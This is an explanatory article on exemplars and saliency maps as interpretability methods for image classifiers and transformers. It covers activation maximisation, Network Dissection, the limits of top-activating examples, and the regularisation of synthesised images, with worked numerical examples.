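# Exemplars and saliency maps as explanations of what deep neural networks have learned

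## How an image classifier works, and two questions asked about it

Exemplars and saliency maps are two kinds of explanation for deep neural networks, programs that pass their input through many layers of simple arithmetic and whose settings are learned in training rather than chosen by a programmer. An exemplar is an image, either a real photograph or one synthesised by computer, used to explain part of a network or one of its decisions. A saliency map is a heat map of one image that gives each part of the image a number for its importance to one output of the network. Researchers built and tested both mainly on image classifiers, which give an image one score per class ("dog", "truck") and pick the class with the highest score.

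### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the amounts of red, green and blue. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The simplest classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products to get a score for a class. With ten classes, it needs ten sets of 3,072 weights. In the Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs*, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) point out two weaknesses of this design. Each class has only one template to match images against, and stretching the image into one long row destroys its spatial structure.

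A convolutional network keeps the pixels in their grid. Its first layer holds a set of small filters, say 5 by 5 pixels and three colours deep, which makes 75 weights per filter. The network slides each filter over the image. At each position, it multiplies the 75 weights by the 75 numbers underneath, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and stores the result. A 5-by-5 filter fits into a 32-by-32 image at 28 × 28 positions, so it produces a 28-by-28 grid of results. Six filters produce six grids, called channels. The next layer's filters slide over these six channels as the first layer's filters slid over the three colours.

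Every stored result is an activation, the value that some part of the network takes on a given input. A unit is any part whose activation one can measure, either a single neuron (one filter at one position) or a whole channel. After computing the weighted sums, the network applies a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function such as ReLU between them, a hundred layers could compute nothing that one layer couldn't, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum. Many networks also shrink their grids between layers by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, a step called pooling.

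The last layer produces the class scores. A function called softmax usually turns them into probabilities, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

P(class c) = exp(S_c) / Σ exp(S_k), where the sum runs over all classes k.

Scores of 3, 1 and 0 for dog, truck and bird become probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The order never changes, so the class with the highest score is also the most probable. But a probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fell, which is one reason explanation methods often use the raw score.

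Convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, according to Li and colleagues, and transformers have taken over since. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They borrowed a design from language processing and changed it as little as they could. They cut an image of height H and width W into square patches with sides of P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. A 512 by 512 pixel image cut into 16-pixel patches gives 1,024 patches of 768 numbers each. The network converts each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), adds information about its position, and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. In each layer, self-attention updates every vector with a weighted mixture of all the others. After the last layer, the network computes the class scores from the class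 token.

Convolutional networks have some of the geometry of images built in, because each filter covers only a small neighbourhood at a time and applies the same weights everywhere. Self-attention spans the whole image from the first layer on, and a transformer has to learn from data which patches are neighbours. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their transformer on ImageNet, the field's standard collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, its accuracy was a few percentage points below that of convolutional networks of similar size. With up to 300 million training images, it matched or outperformed them. Their largest version had 632 million adjustable numbers.

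### Nobody writes the representation

Before deep learning, engineers wrote the intermediate steps of a classifier by hand. One method in Li and colleagues' lecture divides an image of 320 by 240 pixels into squares of 8 by 8 pixels and sorts the edges in each square into nine directions, which gives 40 × 30 × 9 = 10,800 numbers to describe the image. Training determined only the final step, which turned these numbers into class scores, so people could look up what each of the 10,800 numbers meant.

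People choose a deep network's number of layers, the size of its filters, the training images and the measure of error, and an automatic procedure then uses gradients to set the weights. The gradient of an output lists, for each number the output depends on, how fast the output would change if that number rose slightly. For example, the gradient of 3a − 2b is (3, −2), so the result rises with a and falls with b. Backpropagation computes gradients efficiently through many layers, starting at the output and working backwards. During training, the computer takes a small batch of labelled images, measures the error of the network's answers, computes the gradient of that error with respect to every weight, and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. It then repeats these steps with the next batch. The network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*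 (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) went through its 1.3 million training images 70 times, which took about twelve days on one graphics processor.

Training produces a learned representation, the pattern of activations by which the network encodes an image. The first layer is fairly easy to inspect because its filters apply directly to pixels, so one can display their weights as small pictures. These often show edges at various angles or pairs of opposing colours. From the second layer on, the weights apply to the activations of other units and cannot be displayed this way. To inspect these layers, Zeiler and Fergus had to trace activations back to images. They reported corners in the second layer of their network, textures such as mesh in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects such as keyboards in the fifth.

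### What a unit responds to, and what decided this image

Someone studying a trained classifier may want to know what a given part of it responds to across all possible images, or which parts of one particular image led to the classifier's answer. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, gave these two lines of research their usual names. It defines feature visualisation as generating examples of what a network or a part of it responds to, and attribution as studying which part of an example is responsible for a particular activation. Saliency maps are a form of attribution.

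Exemplars mostly serve the general question. The investigator chooses a target, which can be one neuron, a channel, an entire layer or the score of a class, and varies the image until the target's activation is high. A saliency map is made for one fixed image and shows how important each of its pixels or patches is. Some exemplar methods also address single decisions, but they explain an answer by retrieving the training images or typical cases that account for it, not by marking regions of the image being classified.

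An example in Zeiler and Fergus shows that the two questions can have different answers. In a photograph of a car, the channel in the fifth layer that responded most strongly was responding to the lettering on the car. They then slid a grey square across the photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The probability was most sensitive to the wheel. In another photograph, with several objects in it, the strongest channel picked out human faces while the class depended on a dog. A person who looked only at the lettering channel and concluded that the network recognises cars by their lettering would have been wrong about that photograph, because the class score draws on many channels and the strongest may not determine the decision. Three photographs are too few to show how often the two answers differ, but they are enough to show that one can't be inferred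 from the other. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, also in Distill, makes the same distinction, saying that feature visualisation helps show what a network detects but not how it combines those detections into a decision.

Both kinds of method go back to a few papers. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced activation maximisation to show, as an image, what a unit in any layer computes. The method changes an image step by step so that a chosen activation rises. They tried it on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels wide. They also considered picking the real images that excite a unit most, but noted that the investigator still has to work out what those images have in common. In November 2013 Zeiler and Fergus took up both questions with a full-size ImageNet classifier,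 using each channel's nine strongest real examples for one and the sliding grey square for the other. A month later, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) addressed both by computing the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels, keeping the trained network's weights fixed. Following that gradient repeatedly produces a synthetic image of the class in general, while computing it once at a given photograph produces a saliency map for that photograph.

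### A classifier with two pixels

Real classifiers are too large to check by hand, so it helps to have one that isn't. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a network with two inputs that serves the purpose. Let an "image" consist of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each somewhere between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and let the score of the only class be

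S(x₁, x₂) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂).

The middle part, max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), is a single hidden unit with a ReLU. Three images show how the score behaves.

| Image (x₁, x₂) | 1 − x₁ − x₂ | Hidden unit, after ReLU | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The image (0, 1) also scores 1, since the formula treats the pixels alike. One white pixel is enough to give the maximum score, so a second doesn't raise it. Shrikumar and colleagues call this saturation.

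Even here the two questions have different answers. In general, the hidden unit responds to darkness. It is most active on the all-black image and inactive once the two pixels add up to 1. The class score responds to light, but no single image represents it fully, because (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) all reach the maximum. Someone who saw only (1, 0) as an exemplar would probably conclude that the class is about the left pixel. In the particular image (1, 1), neither pixel alone is necessary to its score, which stays at 1 if either one is blackened and drops to 0 if both are. Real photographs are full of this redundancy (a dog has two ears), and a method that tests one region at a time can miss it.

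### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation of a model faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. The paper is about language processing, but its terms apply just as well to images. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model's answer was right.

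Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier with explanations that help users but, by design, have nothing to do with how it works. The system highlights the words that supposedly mattered, choosing random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the answers that come with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the rest, so they make better decisions. The explanations would look successful in an experiment that measured only those decisions. A more accurate explanation can also look worse. A heat map that marked only a car's wheel might look like a mistake, but for Zeiler and Fergus's photograph it would have been closer to the truth than a map of the whole car.

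Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nobody can judge whether an explanation is faithful by whether it seems sensible. Anyone who needs the explanation doesn't already know how the model reasoned, so they can only compare it with how they would have reasoned themselves. How much this matters depends on the use. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it. They suggest that this combination may be the worst possible one for the judge.

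They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves out part of the computation, so a critic can always find some input on which it misleads. The practical question is whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input. They leave open how to measure "enough", which is hard even for the two-pixel classifier, whose entire computation fits on one line. A map of the image (1, 1) could give each pixel half the credit, because together they produced the score, or give both zero, because removing either one alone would not have changed the score. Both maps accurately reflect some aspect of the formula, and the word "importance" is too imprecise to determine which one to draw.

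## Real images that excite a unit most

The simplest exemplars are existing photographs. An investigator passes a large set of images through the trained network, records one unit's activation on each, and looks at the few with the highest activations. The images usually come from outside the training data. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) took its images from ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 photographs kept apart from training.

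If the unit is a whole channel, the investigator must reduce its grid of activations to one number before ranking images, and the ranking depends on the method. For example, in a 28-by-28 grid, image A might produce an activation of 8 at one position and 0 at the other 783, while image B produces 1 everywhere. Image A ranks higher by largest value (8 versus 1), but image B ranks higher by average (1 versus about 0.01). Taking the largest value favours small, distinct objects, and averaging favours textures that fill the picture.

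### Finding the patch responsible

Most of a top-ranked photograph may have had no effect on the unit. The receptive field of an activation is the region of the image that can influence it. In a first layer with 5-by-5 filters, that region is 5 by 5 pixels. Suppose a pooling step then halves the grid's width and height, and a second layer also applies 5-by-5 filters. Each second-layer activation draws on 5 by 5 pooled values, which cover 10 by 10 first-layer positions and therefore 14 by 14 pixels. That is less than half a percent of the area of a 224-by-224 photograph. Viewers can't tell from the whole photograph which region this is, so investigators find the position where the activation peaked and crop the image to the receptive field there.

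Transformers need crops as well, although their attention spans the whole image. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), researchers labelled 6,600 features by hand. They had extracted the features with sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Features in the early layers often fired on only a few patches of an image, sometimes a single one, so the whole images were uninformative. Once the researchers displayed the strongest patches, the early features were consistently interpretable. One first-layer feature responded to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lay inside a single patch.

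Cropping an exemplar can also remove information needed to interpret a feature. The same researchers found features in early layers that fire on a particular row, column or patch of the image, whatever it contains. The exemplars of such a feature share only that position, which cropping discards. In later layers, attention has already mixed information from other patches into each vector, so the patch with the highest activation may not contain what caused it.

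Showing the crop with its surroundings is therefore safer. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) gave people nine strongly activating photographs per feature, each with a heat map of where the feature fired, plus a synthetic image. To score people's descriptions of a feature automatically, they compared the text with 96-by-96-pixel crops around the nine peaks. Using full images instead also gave stable results.

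### Network Dissection

Someone still has to decide what nine crops have in common. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated this step by comparing units' responses with images that people had already labelled. Its dataset, Broden, combines several collections and covers about 1,200 concepts: objects, parts of objects, materials, textures, scenes and colours. Most concepts have masks that mark the exact pixels they occupy. The method treats each unit as a detector of those pixels and works as follows.

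1. Run all the images through the network and collect the unit's activations at every position. Find the threshold T that only 0.5% of them exceed.
2. Enlarge the unit's activation grid on each image to the size of the concept masks, placing each value at the centre of its receptive field and interpolating between values.
3. Mark the pixels where the enlarged activation reaches T. Call this region M.
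4. For each concept, with mask L, compute the intersection over union: IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|. The numerator counts the pixels that lie in both regions, the denominator counts those that lie in at least one, and both sums run over the images.
5. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, provided it is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit is scored for the concept "dog" on three images of 6 by 6 pixels. In the first image, M covers the 9 pixels in rows 2 to 4 and columns 2 to 4, and the dog covers the 12 pixels in rows 3 to 5 and columns 3 to 6. They overlap in rows 3 and 4 of columns 3 and 4, so the intersection is 4 pixels and the union is 9 + 12 − 4 = 17. The second image has no dog, but M covers 3 pixels. In the third, a dog covers 10 pixels, but the unit's activation never reaches T. The IoU is (4 + 0 + 0) / (17 + 3 + 10) = 4/30, or about 0.13. If "grass" scored 0.06 on the same images,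 both concepts would pass the cut-off, and the unit would be labeled "dog" because that score is higher.

The threshold in the first step makes high scores almost impossible for common concepts, so a cut-off of 0.04 is less lenient than it looks. M covers roughly 0.5% of all pixels. If a concept covers 10% of all pixels, its IoU can't be much above 0.5/10 = 0.05, even if every marked pixel lies inside the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of units that count as detectors but not how networks rank.

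Human raters also checked the labels. They looked at 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. Among units for which people had already agreed on a meaning, raters accepted Network Dissection's label for 37% in the first layer of the network and 71% in the fifth. They accepted human-written labels for 82% and 91%. The gap in the first layer is largely because Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early units respond to. For a fourth-layer unit that people had labelled "windows", the best match was the texture "chequered". A unit whose concept is missing from Broden gets a wrong label or none. Later methods such as *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) don't need hand-drawn masks, which makes a larger vocabulary practical.

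Bau and colleagues used their score to test whether it makes sense to label single units. They replaced the 256 channels of a network's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that preserves all the information. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. In that network, at least, concepts matched individual units far more often than they matched arbitrary combinations of units.

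### What happens below the top

Network Dissection discards 99.5% of a unit's activations, and a display of nine images discards even more. In an invented example of how this can mislead, the three photographs out of 10,000 that most excite a unit are close-ups of dog faces, with activations of 9.8, 9.7 and 9.5, so "dog faces" seems a safe label. The investigator then draws a few photographs at random from each part of the activation range.

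| Activation (invented) | Photographs in this range | What the random sample shows |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 10 | 30 | dog faces |
| 7 to 9 | 170 | dogs from the side, a fox |
| 4 to 7 | 800 | cats, sheep, a bear's back |
| 1 to 4 | 2,000 | a fur coat, a sheepskin rug, a cat's tail |
| 0 to 1 | 7,000 | cars, houses, sky |

"Fur" is a better label for the unit than "dog faces". Close-ups of dogs ranked first only because they contain a lot of sharply focused fur. The unit's activation is above 1 on 3,000 photographs, and the top three came from a range of activations that contains 1% of them. Someone who relied on the label "dog faces" would expect the unit to be inactive on a fur coat, and could not explain why it adds to the score of the class "sheep".

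The images that excite a real unit most can be a poor guide to the rest of its behaviour. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) found that the highest range of activations accounts for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect. The inputs that caused lower activations were often very different from the top ones and couldn't be reliably predicted from them. *CLIP-Dissect* reports that its descriptions fitted the top 0.1% of images quite well but were only slightly related to images from the top 1% and 5%. Colour labels continued to fit lower-ranked images better than object labels did.

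*CLIP-Dissect* points out that part of this drift may occur because the dataset runs out of examples. If 20 of 10,000 photographs show pool tables, the top 1% contains 100 photographs, and at least 80 of them show something else even if the unit detects pool tables perfectly. So a change of subject further down the ranking doesn't refute a label unless we also know that the lower activations mean something.

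La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and searched for the best description of each, allowing combinations of up to three concepts. As a control, they ran the same search on untrained networks, whose activations carry no learned meaning, and got vague labels such as "black or blue or sky" everywhere. In the trained network, 93% of units had these vague labels in the lowest range and 37% in the second lowest, but almost none had them in the upper three. This indicates that the lowest activations are mostly noise but the middle ones are not. Within a unit, lower ranges tended to match general things such as buildings or sky, while higher ranges matched more specific objects. One unit responded to streets in every range, but in more specific settings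 as the activation rose. Another matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

Earlier researchers looked only at the top of the activation range and judged 31% of units polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. La Rosa and colleagues looked at the whole range and put the figure at about 85%. Their figure needs some caution because, as they point out, it rests on their own reading of 128 units, and because their rule counted a unit as polysemantic if just one of its five labels was unrelated.

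One remedy is to attach concepts to ranges of a unit's activation instead of to the whole unit. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a neuron's activations on examples of a concept, and assigns the concept the range from μ − τσ to μ + τσ, where the investigator chooses τ. If fur gave the invented unit a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, τ = 2 would assign "fur" the range from 3 to 7. A larger τ includes more images of fur, but also more images of other things. Another remedy, from Oikarinen and Weng, is to describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts and score the description by how well it predicts the neuron's activations on new images, which is a harder test than fitting the top nine. Showing a unit's top nine images is still common, and people do learn something from them. Borowski and colleagues' participants could tell which of two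 new images excited a unit more in 92% of cases, though those images also came from the two extremes of the range.

### Other data, other meanings

The examples that excite a unit most can depend heavily on the dataset searched. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of a language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and looked for the sentences that activated it most. For neuron 221, these were questions about the meaning of songs in a dataset from the website Quora, sentences that began with a date and described an event in Wikipedia, and sentences in which a character pulled out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie in novels. Each set looked coherent, so anyone who had seen only one would have been confident that they understood the neuron.

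To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected 624,712 sentences from four sources. Two annotators examined sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Some sets contained the sentences that most strongly activated one of 25 randomly chosen neurons, some contained those that most strongly activated a random combination of neurons, and some contained random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in 14% of the random sets. But a neuron had on average 2.5 different patterns across the four sources, and the random combinations did as well as the neurons, with patterns in 82% of sets.

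Bau and colleagues' random mixtures lost most of their concepts, which appears to contradict that last figure, but the two studies used different networks and different tests. Bau and colleagues required a unit's strongest responses to overlap with one concept across a whole labelled dataset, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues asked only whether ten sentences had something in common. The second test is much easier to pass. If a random direction passes it four times out of five, a shared theme among ten exemplars is poor evidence that the unit encodes that theme.

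Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect to three causes. First, each source occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the sentences that activate a neuron most come from different regions. Second, similar sentences lie close together within a region, so the few that lie furthest in almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Third, some patterns depended on the annotator: one found a pattern in 56% of cases, and another found more patterns than there were cases. Looking only at the top activations also contributes. For most pairs of sources, the ranges of a neuron's ten highest activations didn't overlap, so the top sentences from one source would have ranked below those from the other if the two had been pooled.

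The study found some evidence that directions in BERT can have a stable meaning. The researchers divided each neuron's activation range into fifths and counted how often common words occurred in each fifth. Within a single source, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily along the range for roughly a quarter of word-neuron pairs. It did so in all four sources for 1.9% of pairs, far more than chance would produce.

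*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that a neuron's label can depend on the collection of images used to choose it. The researchers applied Network Dissection twice to a network that classifies scenes, once with images from ADE20k and once with images from Pascal. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. Some of these neurons may respond to both concepts, but the label from one collection usually scored below the 0.04 cut-off in the other, which is evidence against that as a general explanation. The researchers suspect that differences in the collections' contents cause the disagreement. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

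Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend test images that resemble the network's training data. These fairly represent how the unit usually behaves, but they can't show what it will do on unfamiliar images. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets, and the visualisation tool *Deephys* (2023) applies that idea to vision by displaying the images that most excite a neuron when the data differ from the training data. A label that still fits these images deserves more trust, although no collection of photographs contains everything that might excite a unit.

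### Things that occur together

Photographs also combine things that an investigator wants to separate. La Rosa and colleagues ask whether a unit whose top images all show aeroplanes responds to planes or to planes in the sky. More photographs of flying planes won't distinguish the two, and cropping helps only if the plane and the sky fall in different patches. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) adds that the dataset may not contain the images needed for the comparison.

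La Rosa and colleagues edited images to hide everything except the labelled concept, then compared the unit's activations before and after on a scale where 1 means an unchanged pattern. The average for the highest range of activations was 0.58, so either the surroundings mattered or the labels were incomplete. Hiding most of a photograph could also disturb the activations because it produces an image unlike any in the training data.

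A simpler check is to collect new photographs with and without the concept. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) reports such a test for a network's neurons. The neuron labelled "cross_walk" activated for 91% of images of pedestrian crossings and 29% of other images. The neuron labelled "building" activated for 81% of images of buildings and 73% of others. Its average activations for the two groups were 2.08 and 1.81 respectively, a difference that could easily be chance. A display of its top images could not have revealed that it also responds to most images without buildings, because the display contains no such images.

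Researchers can intervene in a network to test whether it recognizes an object by the things that usually appear with it. ImageNet's photographs of freight cars, for example, often include graffiti. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* traces a transformer's "freight car" feature back to earlier features for graffiti, containers and wheels. The researchers switched off the graffiti feature, along with suspect features in six other classes, and measured how well the network separated images of the real object from images that contained only what usually accompanies it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 84.9% to 84.8%. This is good evidence that the network had been using those features, but weaker evidence that they were named correctly, since a feature that responded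 to any brightly painted metal might have passed the same test.

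## Images synthesised to excite a unit

If every available photograph of a plane also shows sky, an investigator can use Erhan and colleagues' activation maximisation to build an image from scratch that excites the unit. *Feature Visualization* argues that this separates what causes the unit to respond from what accompanies the cause, since sky should appear in the image only if it raises the activation. That argument applies to the unmodified method, which rarely produces a recognisable picture. Every modification that fixes this adds something to the image that didn't come from the unit.

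### The procedure

Let x be the image, f(x) the activation to raise, R(x) a penalty that grows as the image becomes less like what the investigator considers reasonable, and λ the weight of the penalty.

1. Fill x with random noise.
2. Run x through the trained network and compute J(x) = f(x) − λR(x).
3. Use backpropagation to compute the gradient of J with respect to every number in the image, keeping the network's weights fixed.
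4. Move the image a small step along the gradient: x ← x + η∇J(x), where η is the step size.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) used 1,000 steps per image, and *Feature Visualization* used 2,560. When the target is a class, researchers usually raise its raw score rather than its probability. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), for example, does this with networks that analyse tissue samples.

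If a unit only computes a weighted sum of two pixels, we can find its best image by hand. Let the weights be w = (3, −1), so that f(x) = w·x = 3x₁ − x₂, and let the penalty be the squared size of the image, ‖x‖² = x₁² + x₂², with λ = 0.5. Zero stands for grey, positive numbers for lighter pixels and negative ones for darker pixels. Then

J(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ − 0.5(x₁² + x₂²).

The gradient is w − 2λx, which is zero at x = w/(2λ) = (3, −1), a light pixel beside a slightly dark one. For this unit and this penalty, the image is an exact copy of the weights, and the activation is 9 + 1 = 10. Starting from grey with a step size of 0.5, the image passes through (1.5, −0.5), (2.25, −0.75) and (2.63, −0.88), halving the remaining distance each time. Without the penalty, the gradient would stay at (3, −1) and the contrast would grow without limit. Doubling λ halves the contrast but doesn't change the pattern.

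For a deep network, J has many local peaks, so different random starts can lead to different pictures. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the method to a model that predicts brain activity, targeting a brain region known to respond to faces. The start that reached the highest activation did not clearly give the most face-like picture, so the paper recommends choosing among the results by eye. This is practical, but the choice then depends on what the investigator expects the region to respond to.

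### Why the result looks like noise

*Feature Visualization* reports that gradient ascent with no penalty produces an image full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns to which the network responds strongly. This can happen because tiny changes to many pixels add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1 and the gradient's entries average 0.1 in size. If every number moves by just 0.01 in the direction its gradient indicates, the activation rises by roughly 150,528 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 150, and a person would barely notice the change. The same sensitivity allows for adversarial examples, which are images altered almost invisibly so that a network misclassifies them.

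That explains why small changes are enough, but not why they form fine patterns. *Feature Visualization* suggests that the layers that shrink the network's grids are partly responsible, but says that nobody fully understands the effect. Max pooling passes the gradient back only to the largest value in each neighbourhood. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers every second pixel twice and the others once. Both create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, and thousands of steps along that gradient add the pattern to the image.

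The problem persists in newer networks. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, applied activation maximisation to the inside of an image generator. The ascent collapsed into noise for every channel they tried unless they began with a recognisable image. They made this starting image by amplifying the feature while the generator ran, but the result can then stay close to the starting image. For one feature that responded to human figures, one of the three conditions they examined ended in a plain picture much like the one it had started from.

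### Penalties and random shifts

The most direct remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels (total variation) or to blur the image slightly at each step. Both suppress noise, but they also suppress edges, which many units detect.

A smoothness penalty can also push a pixel in the direction that weakens the unit's response. If we subtract a further 0.75(x₁ − x₂)² from J for the two-pixel unit, the best image moves from (3, −1) to (1.5, 0.5). The second pixel is now lighter than grey solely because of the penalty, since the unit has a negative weight for it and would respond more strongly if it were dark. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, another article in Distill, says of synthesised images that every pixel that changed from the initial noise did so because the change made the neuron respond more strongly. The light pixel contradicts this claim for procedures that include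 a smoothness penalty.

The computer can also randomly shift, scale or rotate the image a little before each step, so the ascent raises the average activation over many slightly different versions. *Feature Visualization* shifted its images by up to 16 pixels, scaled them by up to 5%, rotated them by up to 5 degrees and shifted them again by up to 8 pixels.

This removes fine patterns because the responses to them cancel when averaged over small shifts. For example, a filter with weights 1, −1, 1, −1 has a response of 4 to a row of pixels with the same values. After a shift of one pixel the response is −4, so the average over the two positions is 0. If the stripes are twice as wide (1, 1, −1, −1) and the filter matches them, the response is 4 before the shift and 0 after it, so the average is 2 and the stripes survive.

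Shifting the image works less well for units that do depend on exact position. Some of the transformer features in the previous section fired only on a particular row or column of patches, or on a corner inside a single patch. Shifts of up to 16 pixels, the width of a patch in many vision transformers, would probably hide what distinguishes these features. Investigators still routinely combine these remedies. For example, *SALVE* (2025) uses a penalty on squared pixel values, a total-variation penalty and random transformations.

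### Adjusting waves instead of pixels

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Wide waves (low frequencies) carry broad areas of light and dark, and narrow waves (high frequencies) carry fine detail. In photographs the wide waves are much stronger. *Feature Visualization* therefore adjusts the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels. It scales the adjustments so that narrow waves grow more slowly, and treats the colours in a similar way.

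For two pixels, the wide wave is the average brightness m and the narrow one is half the difference, d, so x₁ = m + d and x₂ = m − d. With the original penalty, J becomes 2m + 4d − m² − d², which still peaks at (3, −1). If d changes at a quarter of the speed of m, the first three steps of size 0.5 from grey lead to (1.5, 0.5), about (1.9, 0.1) and about (2.2, −0.2), so the second pixel is light at first and turns dark at the third step.

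This remedy would therefore change nothing in the example if the ascent ran for enough steps. *Feature Visualization* reports that, in practice, the images keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, so people stop the ascent before it converges. The article leaves open whether the new coordinates only speed up the ascent or also lead it to different peaks.

Zhu and Cangelosi used Fourier coordinates to compare three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. All four produced red and black spots for the class "ladybug". The smallest convolutional network tended to repeat small copies of the object, while the transformer's pictures were more abstract and had no clear outlines. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute the difference to the transformer's use of attention across the whole image, but the method could also be the cause. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks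 with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) averaged the frequencies of such pictures over all 1,000 ImageNet classes for a vision transformer. They found far more energy in the high frequencies than photographs contain, and did not see this with older convolutional networks. Comparing architectures with a method that suits only some of them reveals little about how the networks differ.

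### Borrowing from photographs

A stronger remedy is to learn from photographs what images look like. In 2016 Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues took a generator, a network trained to turn a short list of numbers z into a realistic image G(z), and searched for the z that maximises f(G(z)). The resulting pictures look much more like photographs, but *Feature Visualization* and Fel and colleagues both object that nobody can tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator. In the two-pixel case, a generator that could only make uniform images would give (1, 1) for the unit with weights (3, −1), and the picture would show no sign of the negative weight.

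Fel and colleagues designed MACO to produce realistic images without a generator. It treats an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests lie). MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet photographs, and the ascent changes only the phases. They chose to vary the phases because people recognise objects mainly by phase. Fixing the magnitudes halves the number of values to adjust, and MACO needs only two random transformations, crops and added noise.

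With two pixels, the waves are the sum and the difference, and each phase is a plus or minus sign. If photographs have an average sum of 4 and an average difference of 1, the best image for the same unit is (2.5, 1.5). The unit's weights determine the signs, and photographs determine everything else, including the contrast. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), which uses MACO, goes too far in claiming that MACO keeps the image within the distribution of natural images. Shapeless clouds, made by combining natural magnitudes with random phases, also satisfy the constraint.

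Fel and colleagues also measured the drawbacks of the remedies. They made images for classes of a vision transformer called FlexiViT, removed the random transformations, and recorded the class score and the images' distance from real photographs of the class, measured inside the network. The MACO rows are for images without the optional mask that fades unimportant areas.

| Procedure | Class score reached | Distance from real images |
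|---|---|---|
| MACO with crops and noise | 5.05 | 618 |
| MACO with noise only | 8.18 | 680 |
| MACO with neither | 11.7 | 707 |
| Fourier coordinates with transformations | 3.22 | 673 |
| Fourier coordinates without them | 12.4 | 736 |

The transformations made the images more natural but reduced the class score by more than half. In these cases, images described as maximally activating score far below the maximum that the same search can reach.

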